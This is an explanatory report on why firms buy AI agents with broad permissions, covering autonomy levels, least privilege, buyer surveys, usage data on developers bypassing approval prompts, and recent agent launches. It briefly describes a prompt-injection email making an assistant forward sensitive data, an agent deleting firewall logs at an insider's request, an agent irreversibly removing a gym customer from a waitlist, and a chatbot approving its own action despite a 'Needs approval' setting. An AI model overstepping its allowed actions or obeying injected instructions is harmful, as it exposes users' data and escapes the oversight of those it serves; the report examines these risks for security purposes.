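# Buyer demand for autonomous AI agents with broad permissions

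## AI agents, permissions and the firms that buy them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through software, not only by answering in text. A chatbot can tell a shop's customer how to return a broken kettle, while an agent can find the order, check it against the returns policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. To do this, the agent needs accounts, passwords and some freedom to act before a person reviews its work. The firm that buys it has considerable influence over how much access and freedom it gets. Firms that give too much may cause accidents, and by paying for agents that work unsupervised, they may also encourage AI developers to build more of them.

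### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, the model cannot issue a refund. The product around it supplies a goal, instructions and a list of tools, each a named operation that other software can carry out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

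A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $40 back. The model produces a plan and then a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool ("look up order") and gives the order number. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, showing that the $40 order was paid for by card and delivered on Monday. The model looks up the returns policy, which covers damaged goods for thirty days, and then calls the refund tool. The payment system returns a confirmation, and the model writes to the customer. If the lookup had failed, the model would have read the error message and tried something else, whereas older automation follows a fixed script and breaks at that point. Because agents can adapt in this way, nobody can list in advance everything they will try.

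An AI agent's tool call is a request, which software between the model and, for example, a payment system can block. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, such as updating a record or sending a message. The tools that firms have reason to restrict are mostly of the second kind.

An agent can reach the shop's systems through a programming interface, a fixed set of operations that one program offers to others. The shop can then issue a key that works only for "look up order" and "refund order". Alternatively, the agent can operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which is called computer use. The model receives a picture of the screen, outputs a click or some typing, and receives the next picture. This works with nearly any program that a person can use, including old ones without a programming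 interface, and the firm does not have to connect its systems one by one. But it gives the firm coarser control, because the agent can do anything on the screen that the logged-in account can do.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action that a permission setting covered. In agent mode, where the model drives a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent freely took actions that needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. These results cover only one product over those two months. A firm can still restrict such an agent by giving its browser an account with few rights, but that limit comes from the account rather than the agent product.

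### Autonomy and permissions

An agent's permissions are the actions its accounts and settings allow it to take and the data they allow it to reach. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person approving or checking it. An agent can have broad permissions and little autonomy, or the reverse. The field has no settled terms for these. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes nearly the same distinction but uses "agency" for the scope of permitted action.

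If the shop's refund agent can only read order records, it can recommend a refund, but its errors alone cannot move money. With write access to the payment system, it can issue refunds itself, and the shop may cap each one at $50 or set no cap. Separately, the shop may require a clerk's approval for every refund, only for those above a certain amount, or for none. An agent with no cap has broad permissions but little autonomy if a clerk must approve each refund. If it can pay out up to $50 without approval, it has a great deal of autonomy within narrow permissions.

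These controls fail in different ways. An approval rule works only if the clerk checks requests carefully. A cap applies regardless of what the model outputs, but it limits only what it measures. With a $50 cap per refund and no daily limit, a malfunctioning agent can still pay out $50,000 overnight in a thousand refunds. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after forty. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for stricter limits on irreversible acts, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A refund falls between the two because recovering a mistaken payment depends on the customer's honesty.

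Autonomy itself comes in degrees. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five, according to the role that remains for the user. Applied to refunds, with a clerk as the user, they look roughly like this:

| The clerk's role | What happens to a refund request |
|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk handles the case and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft |
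| Collaborator | Clerk and agent plan the work together and split it, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk about matters of judgement, such as a goodwill payment |
| Approver | The agent proceeds alone except in specified risky cases, say refunds above $200 |
| Observer | The agent does everything and the clerk can only watch |

In their worked example, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only the level of autonomy, which they treat as a design decision. A very capable agent can still be built to stop before every action, so a rise in capability does not by itself explain a fall in supervision. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their scheme for sorting agents that firms build for themselves. AWS's own scale, by contrast, raises permissions and autonomy together in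 four steps, from a calendar assistant that can only look up free times to one that reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday and books the slot unasked. This fairly describes how products tend to grow, but it leaves out the mixed cases, where a buyer accepts more of one in exchange for less of the other.

Telling an agent not to do something does not remove its permission to do it. A shop might write "never refund more than $50" into the agent's instructions while letting the agent's account pay out any sum. The model will usually comply, but it could still issue a larger refund. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a volunteer community that publishes lists of software security risks, therefore recommends that the connected system, rather than the model, check whether each request is allowed. AWS also argues for fixed controls outside the agent, which an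 attacker cannot bypass by manipulating the model.

### Least privilege, and why firms depart from it

Least privilege is the security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent might be allowed to read the order in question but not the whole customer file, and to issue refunds up to a cap but not change bank details. Its access would expire when the case closes.

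The rule guards against mistakes and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email using a ready-made plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker's email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A plug-in that couldn't send messages, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message would each have prevented this, and the assistant could still have summarised email.

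Government security agencies go further. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises firms to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would stop most agents from paying refunds.

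Security specialists now rate the problem as more serious. OWASP ranked excessive agency, its term for surplus functions, permissions and autonomy, sixth on its 2025 list of risks and third in the edition it announced in September (OWASP, 2026). The newer edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. The ranking shows which risks specialists think firms should fix first, but it does not measure what share of agents have too much access or how often that access does harm.

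Competent firms give an agent more access than it needs mostly because narrow access takes work. Someone has to find out which records a task requires, create an account that reaches only those, and repeat the process when the task changes. OWASP's advice to replace an all-purpose tool, such as one that runs any command on a machine, with one that can only write a file is sound, but someone has to build the file-writing tool. In one hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and checks those permissions only on the day it installs the agent. An attacker who breaks into a minor connected tool then gains all of the agent's access and can approve payments under its trusted name.

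The other reason buyers want broad permissions is that an agent without the access it needs can't finish the task. If a customer paid for the kettle with a gift card and the refund agent can't reach the gift-card ledger, the case goes back to a clerk and the firm loses the saving. Approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow a particular action before the agent takes it, have the same effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic concedes that they cause friction when a task needs dozens of actions, and that an agent which stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that view, but the lost saving in the gift-card case supports it.

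Better tools would ease the conflict, but few exist so far. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, nearly all from the research literature. None combined low user effort, precise rules and predictable enforcement. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user often or to rely on automatic review by another model, with little for the user to see or adjust. A buyer who wants tight limits without constant interruption may have to build some of the tools itself.

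### Who controls which settings

Several parties are involved when an AI agent issues a refund. The lab that develops the underlying model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, shapes how the model behaves in situations its instructions don't cover. Anthropic trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing instead of assuming. It reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A buyer can add instructions but cannot redo the training.

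The maker of the agent product, sometimes the lab and sometimes another firm, writes the software around the model. It decides which tools exist, which approval settings a customer sees and what the defaults are. Requiring approval can take little code. In *Guardrails and human review*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, one setting on a "cancel order" tool makes the agent pause until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. Product makers can also offer a setting that doesn't do quite what its label says, and a buyer can hardly be held responsible for that. Michael and Roesner found that with "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, in one case the creation of an email draft, and that the user could prevent this only by withdrawing the tool.

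Many agents run on computers rented from cloud hosts. According to AWS, these hosts supply identity and access management, private networks, encryption keys and activity logs. The customer usually decides which of these security controls to use.

The buyer is the organisation that pays for the agent and decides where it runs and what it may access. The law often calls this organisation the "deployer". In the refund example, the buyer chooses whether the account can write or only read, sets the cap, and decides which payments a clerk must see. Anthropic asks customers to think carefully about these choices because its own safeguards against prompt injection are not guaranteed to work. This request benefits Anthropic by moving some of the burden onto the customer, but the customer does make these choices.

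Employees control less, but they word the requests, click "approve", and in some products can select "always allow" for an action and never see the prompt again. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, the employer and an employee both contribute to the harm. A firm lets an agent that installs software patches write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs, which its permissions allow.

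Third parties have no control over an agent's settings. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. In the process, it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The loss was trivial, but that customer had neither bought the agent nor agreed to its use. A refund agent could similarly harm a customer by confusing their account with someone else's.

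Because so many parties are involved, the decision that caused an accident can be hard to find, especially when several agents pass work to each other and each keeps only part of the log.

### Accidents and the race

Whether a buyer is responsible for an accident depends on what the agent could access, what its task required, who chose its settings, and whether more restrictive ones would have prevented the loss. Incident reports, access logs, and experiments on whether human approval catches errors are relevant evidence. Buyers are usually criticized for granting unnecessary autonomy, which means access or freedom from review that they could have withheld at a cost smaller than the expected harm it adds, counting harm to everyone. Leaving an agent unsupervised is sometimes reasonable by this definition, since a clerk's time may cost more than the occasional mistaken $10 refund.

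Responsibility for the autonomy race, in which labs compete to release agents that do more with less human supervision, depends on what the labs would have done if buyers had wanted something else. Accident reports cannot show that, so the relevant evidence is what labs released and when, what customers were asking for at the time, and whether sales or usage influenced the next product. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic pressure to give AI systems ever broader permissions, even where people start out careful. Their forecast is based on incentives, and they have not measured how demand affected any particular release.

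A buyer can also be to blame for adding to the demand for autonomy but not for adding to the risk of an accident, or vice versa. A bank that buys the most autonomous agent on the market and confines it to a read-only account adds to the demand but very little to the risk. A shop that gives last year's agent the owner's password adds to the risk but very little to the demand.

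## What buyers say they want and what access they grant

Agents save firms money mainly by saving staff time, and each approval uses up some of that time, so buyers have an obvious reason to want autonomy. It is harder to establish how much autonomy they want and how much access they grant, because firms are more cautious in surveys than people are when an agent is waiting for permission.

### The labour motive

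Suppose a shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and a clerk spends six minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. The shop buys an agent that prepares every case, and the clerk now spends two minutes checking the order and the policy before approving the payment. Checking takes 33 hours, so the shop saves 67. If the agent instead stops three times per case, before the lookup, the payment and the email, and each stop takes the clerk a minute and a half, checking takes 75 hours and the shop saves 25. A ten-second glance at each payment would cut checking to under three hours, but a clerk can't open and read an order in that time.

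The shop can also get most of the saving by letting the agent pay only small refunds on its own. If nine refunds in ten are under $50, the agent can pay those and send the other hundred to the clerk, who needs a little over three hours for them. The agent needs no wider access for this than it had before, so saving labour is a better explanation of why firms want autonomy than of why they grant broad permissions.

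Business customers use AI mostly to hand work over. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use its Claude models, sorts use into automation, where the user gives Claude a task and takes the result, and augmentation, where the user refines the work with Claude or learns from it. Among customers who connect Claude to their own software through its programming interface, 77% of transcripts showed automation and 12% augmentation. In the Claude chat app, the split was nearly even. The businesses also used Claude more for the tasks that cost most to run, and Anthropic infers that they care more about what a model can do and what the automated task is worth than about the price of running it.

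But automation in this sense requires no permissions. A program that sends Claude ten thousand invoices and asks for the total on each one counts as automation, even though Claude can't pay any of them. The programming interface also connects pieces of software, often with no person to collaborate with, which would raise the share of use counted as automation whatever the buyer thought about supervision. A clerk may also check the totals later, where Anthropic can't see it.

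The next edition, Anthropic (2026), covers November 2025. Automation still dominated business use, and office and administrative work, such as managing email and customer records, had risen by three percentage points since August to 13% of transcripts. Among users of the chat app, automation had overtaken augmentation in August, but augmentation led again by November, 52% to 45%, so their use did not shift steadily towards delegation.

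People delegate more in some products than in others, even for the same work. The June edition, Anthropic (2026), rated how much people left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the chat app and Cowork, its agent for office work. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the gap came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kind of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when both products ran the same model. Some of this must reflect who chooses which product, but it also suggests that a product's design affects how much its customers delegate, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they wanted before they bought it.

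Firms have pursued labour savings most openly in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, told shareholders in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reported that Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 staff to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000, largely thanks to AI. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in these plans and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person.

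This was less of a retreat than it sounded. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski soon clarified that the new recruits were a pilot group working remotely. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that the firm hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand support workers it hired through contractors. Meanwhile the AI's share of the work grew, and Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that November that it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and saving about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Klarna later moved into agents for shoppers, giving a small group of users an assistant meant to shop, arrange bookings and manage returns on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant*.

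Klarna corrected poor service by letting customers ask for a person. This did not add supervision, because that person does not check what the AI does for other customers. The episode is good evidence that a buyer will go too far in pursuit of savings and then partly reverse. But Klarna reversed because of complaints about quality, and an agent with far too much access can give excellent service until something goes wrong.

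Salesforce, an American software company, made a larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and the company said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff into other jobs. Salesforce also sells customer-service agents, so the announcement promoted its own product. Neither company's figures separate the cuts made possible by AI from those that management would have made anyway.

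When asked why they are buying agents, executives choose some other reasons more often than cutting costs. For *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a 2026 study with the IT services company Infosys, the analyst firm HFS Research asked 505 decision makers at very large companies to choose their main reasons. Some 47% chose rethinking their business model or structure, 40% chose the expectations of customers or partners, and 32% chose pressure to cut costs. Rethinking the business model can include employing fewer people, and it is a more comfortable answer. Asked what they had gained so far, 24% reported labour or cost savings and 28% reported no measurable value. Some 27% said their service or platform partners were shaping their plans, so those buyers' demand comes partly from the firms that supply them.

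### What buyers tell surveys

Buyers answered direct questions about autonomy or access in four surveys. HFS Research asked about sensitive data. For *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026), PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, asked heads of product about autonomy. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked about changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Plumb (2026) reported the results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Cequence, which sells security software, worked with the research firm EMA on a survey about excessive access.

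| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence, November 2025 | 60 chief product officers at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | Granting agents "meaningful autonomy" | Refusals down from 98.3% in August to 63.3% |
| HFS Research and Infosys, 2026 | 505 decision makers at the world's 2,000 or so largest companies | Granting agents broad access to sensitive data | 12% comfortable |
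| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members, about 118 of them at firms that deploy autonomous agents | Letting certain production changes through on automated test results alone | Among firms with agents, 56% allow it or are building towards it, down from 75% in July; 42% expect to keep human review, up from 20% |
| Cequence and EMA | 202 respondents | Whether agents' access is excessive, and whether the firm enforces least privilege | 94% confident that it is not excessive; 33% enforce least privilege |

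The PYMNTS result is the most dramatic, but it comes from the smallest sample. Of 60 executives, 59 (98.3%) refused in August and 38 (63.3%) in November. PYMNTS Intelligence variously describes what the others accepted as "meaningful autonomy", "active permissions" and access to directories, and a product chief might well agree to directory access but not to meaningful autonomy. It also reports that 30.8% of technology firms were ready to give agents full access. November's percentages fit a sample of 13 technology firms, so that would be four companies. The mix of firms also seems to have changed. In August, 4.3% of services companies were using or piloting agents, which is one company out of 23, but the November figures imply that only 16 services companies took part. Some of the 35-point fall may therefore come from asking different firms.

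VentureBeat's question is much more precise, and Plumb is careful about its limits. The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (53% against 44%), but this doesn't explain the fall in the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes. Among those decision makers alone, that share fell from 88% to 61%. In the same month, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, which Plumb takes as a sign that firms kept investing in ways of testing agents. But companies rarely adopt a testing tool that quickly, and the August survey more likely reached a different kind of firm. That difference, rather than a real change of opinion, could also explain the shift in answers about human review.

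The 56% also includes firms with very different practices. About 32% of the firms with agents already let some changes through unreviewed, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. A company that lets an agent fix typos on its help pages would count among the 32%. Respondents had reason for caution, since 61% of those whose firms test agents before release had, within the past year, seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

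The words "broad" and "sensitive" in the HFS question make respondents more likely to say no, so the 12% who were still comfortable are perhaps more surprising than the rest. On a differently worded question in the same survey, 80% agreed that agents need access to detailed performance and activity data to improve how work is done. The two answers are compatible, since a firm may be willing to show an agent its delivery times but not its payroll. But a vendor could quote only the 80% to show demand for access, and a security company only the 12% to show reluctance. At 60% of the firms, the most advanced agent deployed did a single task or followed multi-step rules, and only 7% had one that coordinated work across people or other agents with little human involvement.

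The Cequence and EMA survey comes closest to comparing belief with practice. If all 202 respondents answered both questions, at least 61% were confident that their agents' access was not excessive but did not enforce the rule that would keep it from becoming excessive. They might be right, since a firm can give an agent narrow access without a system that enforces it everywhere. More likely, many of them had never checked. It is easy to say one is confident, and a security manager who admits to doubts is admitting to a failure at work.

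Sponsors can mislead without falsifying anything, since they choose the questions and the headline. Cequence gains if readers see a gap between confidence and enforcement, and Infosys gains if they accept the HFS study's conclusion that firms must redesign their operations before they can benefit from agents. Respondents also selected themselves, and people who volunteer to answer questions about agent reliability probably think about it more than their colleagues do. They may be enthusiasts or may have had a recent problem with an agent, and nobody can tell which group is larger. A bigger sample would not fix this. Even if respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way for the PYMNTS figure and 9 for VentureBeat's 56%.

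The surveys seem to conflict, with buyers growing bolder in late 2025 and more cautious in the summer of 2026. Buyers may have changed their minds in the nine months between, but the questions differ enough that both trends could be real at once. A firm that would not let an agent do anything alone in August 2025 could let one sort customer feedback by November and still require an engineer to approve changes to its live website the next summer. The people differ too. PYMNTS asked heads of product, who gain from faster launches, while VentureBeat asked about a step where an engineer usually takes the blame for failures. Together, the surveys suggest that many large buyers want agents to do more and that a large share of them still want a person to give final approval, but they are not enough to estimate how fast demand for autonomy is growing.

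### What users let agents do

Usage records measure what people did, so they aren't skewed by people giving answers that make them look prudent. Most of the published records come from one lab and one product, Claude Code, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. When Anthropic announced a programme for outside researchers, it acknowledged that labs' own analyses "often answer the lab’s questions", while public datasets lean towards casual use.

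Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when its default setting required a person to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

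Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. In its view, beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The reasons people had for interrupting favour The Decoder's reading. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help to continue on their own. These users are paying attention, and some would no doubt notice a dangerous command, but they interrupt mostly to steer the work.

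Experience may not be the cause of the difference either. The study followed people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These people probably already differed from the average new user when they signed up. The study also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, Anthropic concludes that users were extending more trust to models that could already do more than people allowed them to. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the smooth growth is evidence that something besides capability contributed.

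Outside researchers have also found plenty of human involvement. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real conversations with coding agents, shows that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to the agent. They pushed back far more often once a turn had finished, after roughly 46% of prompts, and did so even when the agent was writing all the code. Correcting mistakes afterward works well for code, which a developer can rewrite or restore from an earlier version, but it would be little use to the shop whose agent had already sent the refund.

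By the summer of 2026, many users no longer relied much on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most prompts concern harmless commands that even a careful person would nearly always approve. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but the comparison isn't clean. People often reject a plan because they want the job done differently, and they have no such reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

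Settings are better evidence, because users have to change them on purpose. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered any command. Another 43% had allowed the agent to start, for example, any Python program. Anthropic regards this as practically the same thing, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. And 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

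Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. But its figures on settings do not depend on that argument, and they show that a great many developers had already chosen to remove the prompts. Anthropic also reports an experiment in which most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

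Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated that people made about 70% of the significant decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew the subject well delegated more per instruction. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for a novice's. Permissions matter most in decisions about how to do the work, which people mostly leave to the agent, though the division of labour otherwise seems sensible. For example, a person may decide that a test database should be rebuilt, and the agent then picks the command, which may point at the wrong database.

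The work also moved closer to live systems, as the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% over those seven months. The study excludes sessions in which no person takes part interactively, and these are a substantial share of Claude Code's use. Its figures on approvals and interruptions therefore omit agents that run unattended on a nightly timer, the kind that worries security agencies.

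*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers explain these habits, using interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a subsequent survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Speed was a common reason. One interviewee felt that reviewing everything defeated the purpose of the tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read none of the code and only tested it at the end before shipping it.

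Most of the same developers ruled out some kinds of access entirely. Some 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. They were more open to limited access: 98.1% were more willing to grant permission when the agent could only read, and four in five when it worked in an isolated environment or had clearly bounded access. These preferences are close to the principle of least privilege, which the developers seem to have arrived at by common sense.

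Buyers probably grant agents more access than they say they want to, largely because broad permissions cover sensitive data without mentioning it. A developer who would refuse a request to read the company's passwords may have given the agent standing permission to run any Python program, and such a program can read any file the developer's account can, including those passwords. Salerno and colleagues and Anthropic studied different people, so their results don't show how many people both grant such permissions and rule out access to sensitive data. But about half of users grant them and more than half of practitioners rule out that access, so the overlap is unlikely to be small. One interviewee had a milder problem after giving an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and found that it had changed others as well.

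Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. Their evidence has the usual weaknesses of self-report, and they recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may attract people with strong views on the subject. But people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the third who admitted to becoming less careful are more likely an undercount than an overcount.

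### Developers and the firms that employ them

Most of these records describe individual users rather than the firms that buy agents. The Claude Code figures on approvals and settings don't separate hobbyists, freelancers and employees of large companies. In the practitioner survey, 30.8% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. If people are generally more careful at work, the overall figures overstate how freely employees grant access, by an unknown amount.

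The best public evidence on what organisations do comes from Anthropic's programming interface, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. Overall, organisations look much more cautious in this study than in the settings files.

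A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to complex tasks having more steps, which makes approving each one impractical. Claude estimated all these figures from the text surrounding each call. Anthropic could not see whether a customer checked the results afterwards, or whether an apparent trade or theft of data was only a test. Long coding jobs with thousands of small edits also count for more in the sample than an agent that makes one payment a day. The figures therefore describe the bulk of agents' activity, and a buyer with a badly configured payments agent would hardly show up in them.

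A firm and its developers can also control agents at different points. The 42% of VentureBeat's respondents with agents who expect to keep human approval mean approval before a change reaches customers. A developer who bypasses permission checks usually works at an earlier stage, on a copy of the code, and a colleague may still review the result before release. Adobe, one of several customers that Anthropic presents as success stories for its automated check, uses agents this way to build pages for its website, and its engineers review the finished work. So a company can truthfully report that a person approves every production change even if many of its developers don't approve the agent's actions during the work.

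Review before release protects the production system only if the agent cannot reach that system from the developer's computer. If the developer's account also has the password to the live database, an agent with its checks bypassed could change the data directly, without review. Neither the surveys nor the usage records measure how often firms allow this. The nearest thing to an estimate is the 33% enforcing least privilege in the Cequence and EMA survey, which is not encouraging.

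Employers can stop developers from bypassing permissions, and they can also overrule their developers' settings. Administrators of Claude Code can set a default mode for the whole organisation. Garner Health made the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto adopted the same check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions, so the firm in effect chose more supervision than its staff had. Two examples picked by the seller aren't enough to tell how many buyers pay this much attention, but they show that a firm whose developers work with every check switched off has usually had another option, even if it never made a decision about it.

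Users who bypass permission prompts do not always want less control. When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what they would change about their tools, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what an agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them all the time. A lab that looks only at its usage data will see that person switching off the prompts and could easily conclude that customers want an agent with fewer limits.

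## How demand has changed the products labs release

Two product histories from 2026 come close to showing that labs noticed what users were doing and shipped products they would otherwise have shipped later or never. In one, an independent programmer's autonomous agent drew a huge following, and larger companies released rivals within weeks. In the other, Anthropic stopped asking most users of its coding agent to approve each action, after many of them had found ways around the approval prompts. Outsiders can date these events fairly well, but they can only infer what the companies would have done without the demand.

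### OpenClaw and its rivals

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, which means that anyone can run and modify its code for free. It runs continuously on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can manage email and control a web browser. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, built the first version in an hour because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*

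OpenClaw came out in November 2025 under another name and became popular in late January. By early February it had more than 145,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. In late March The Information, a technology news site, reported more than 400,000 downloads in a single day. These figures measure curiosity better than use, since people can star a program without using it and one person can download it many times. They also reveal little about demand from firms. But some users bought a separate computer just to keep OpenClaw away from their other devices, which suggests that they badly wanted such an agent but did not fully trust it.

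OpenAI announced on February 15, about three weeks after OpenClaw took off, that it had hired its creator, Peter Steinberger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had approached him too. Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". Steinberger wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he said would take much more thought about safety. Altman expected the work to become a core part of OpenAI's products quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. Gizmodo, a technology news site, called the hire an attempt by OpenAI to "win back its mojo" now that agents were attracting more hype than chatbots. OpenClaw's popularity got Steinberger the job, but the hire alone doesn't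 show that demand changed the products OpenAI released.

Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reported that the excitement had led Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others to fast-track autonomous products that businesses would find easier to accept. On March 11, the AI search company Perplexity announced Personal Computer, software that works around the clock on a customer's Mac mini with access to its files and applications. The chipmaker Nvidia followed on March 16 with NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with added security controls. The same week, Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people use a phone to give tasks to an agent on their computer. On March 23, eight weeks after OpenClaw took off, Anthropic added computer use to Claude Code and to its office agent, Cowork.

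The companies gave different reasons. Nvidia's product was openly a response to OpenClaw and could not have existed without it. Perplexity pitched itself as a more secure alternative. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) says the company shared computer use early to learn where it worked and where it fell short, a reason that would apply with or without a popular rival.

Anthropic had also released Cowork to both individuals and firms before OpenClaw took off. Anthropic said in its January announcement that developers had begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding, and that "this prompted us to build Cowork". Every, a technology newsletter that reviewed Cowork on its first day, reported that Anthropic brought the launch forward for the same reason. Of the labs covered here, Anthropic comes closest to admitting that its users changed both what it built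 and when. Cowork went first to subscribers on the most expensive individual plan, then to those on the cheaper Pro plan on January 16, and to Team and Enterprise customers on January 23.

Those users wanted an agent for more kinds of work, which is different from wanting one with less supervision. Cowork lets the user choose which folders the agent can see, and it asks before taking significant actions. Cowork also affected demand in turn. Axios reports that the stir over it sent new users to OpenClaw.

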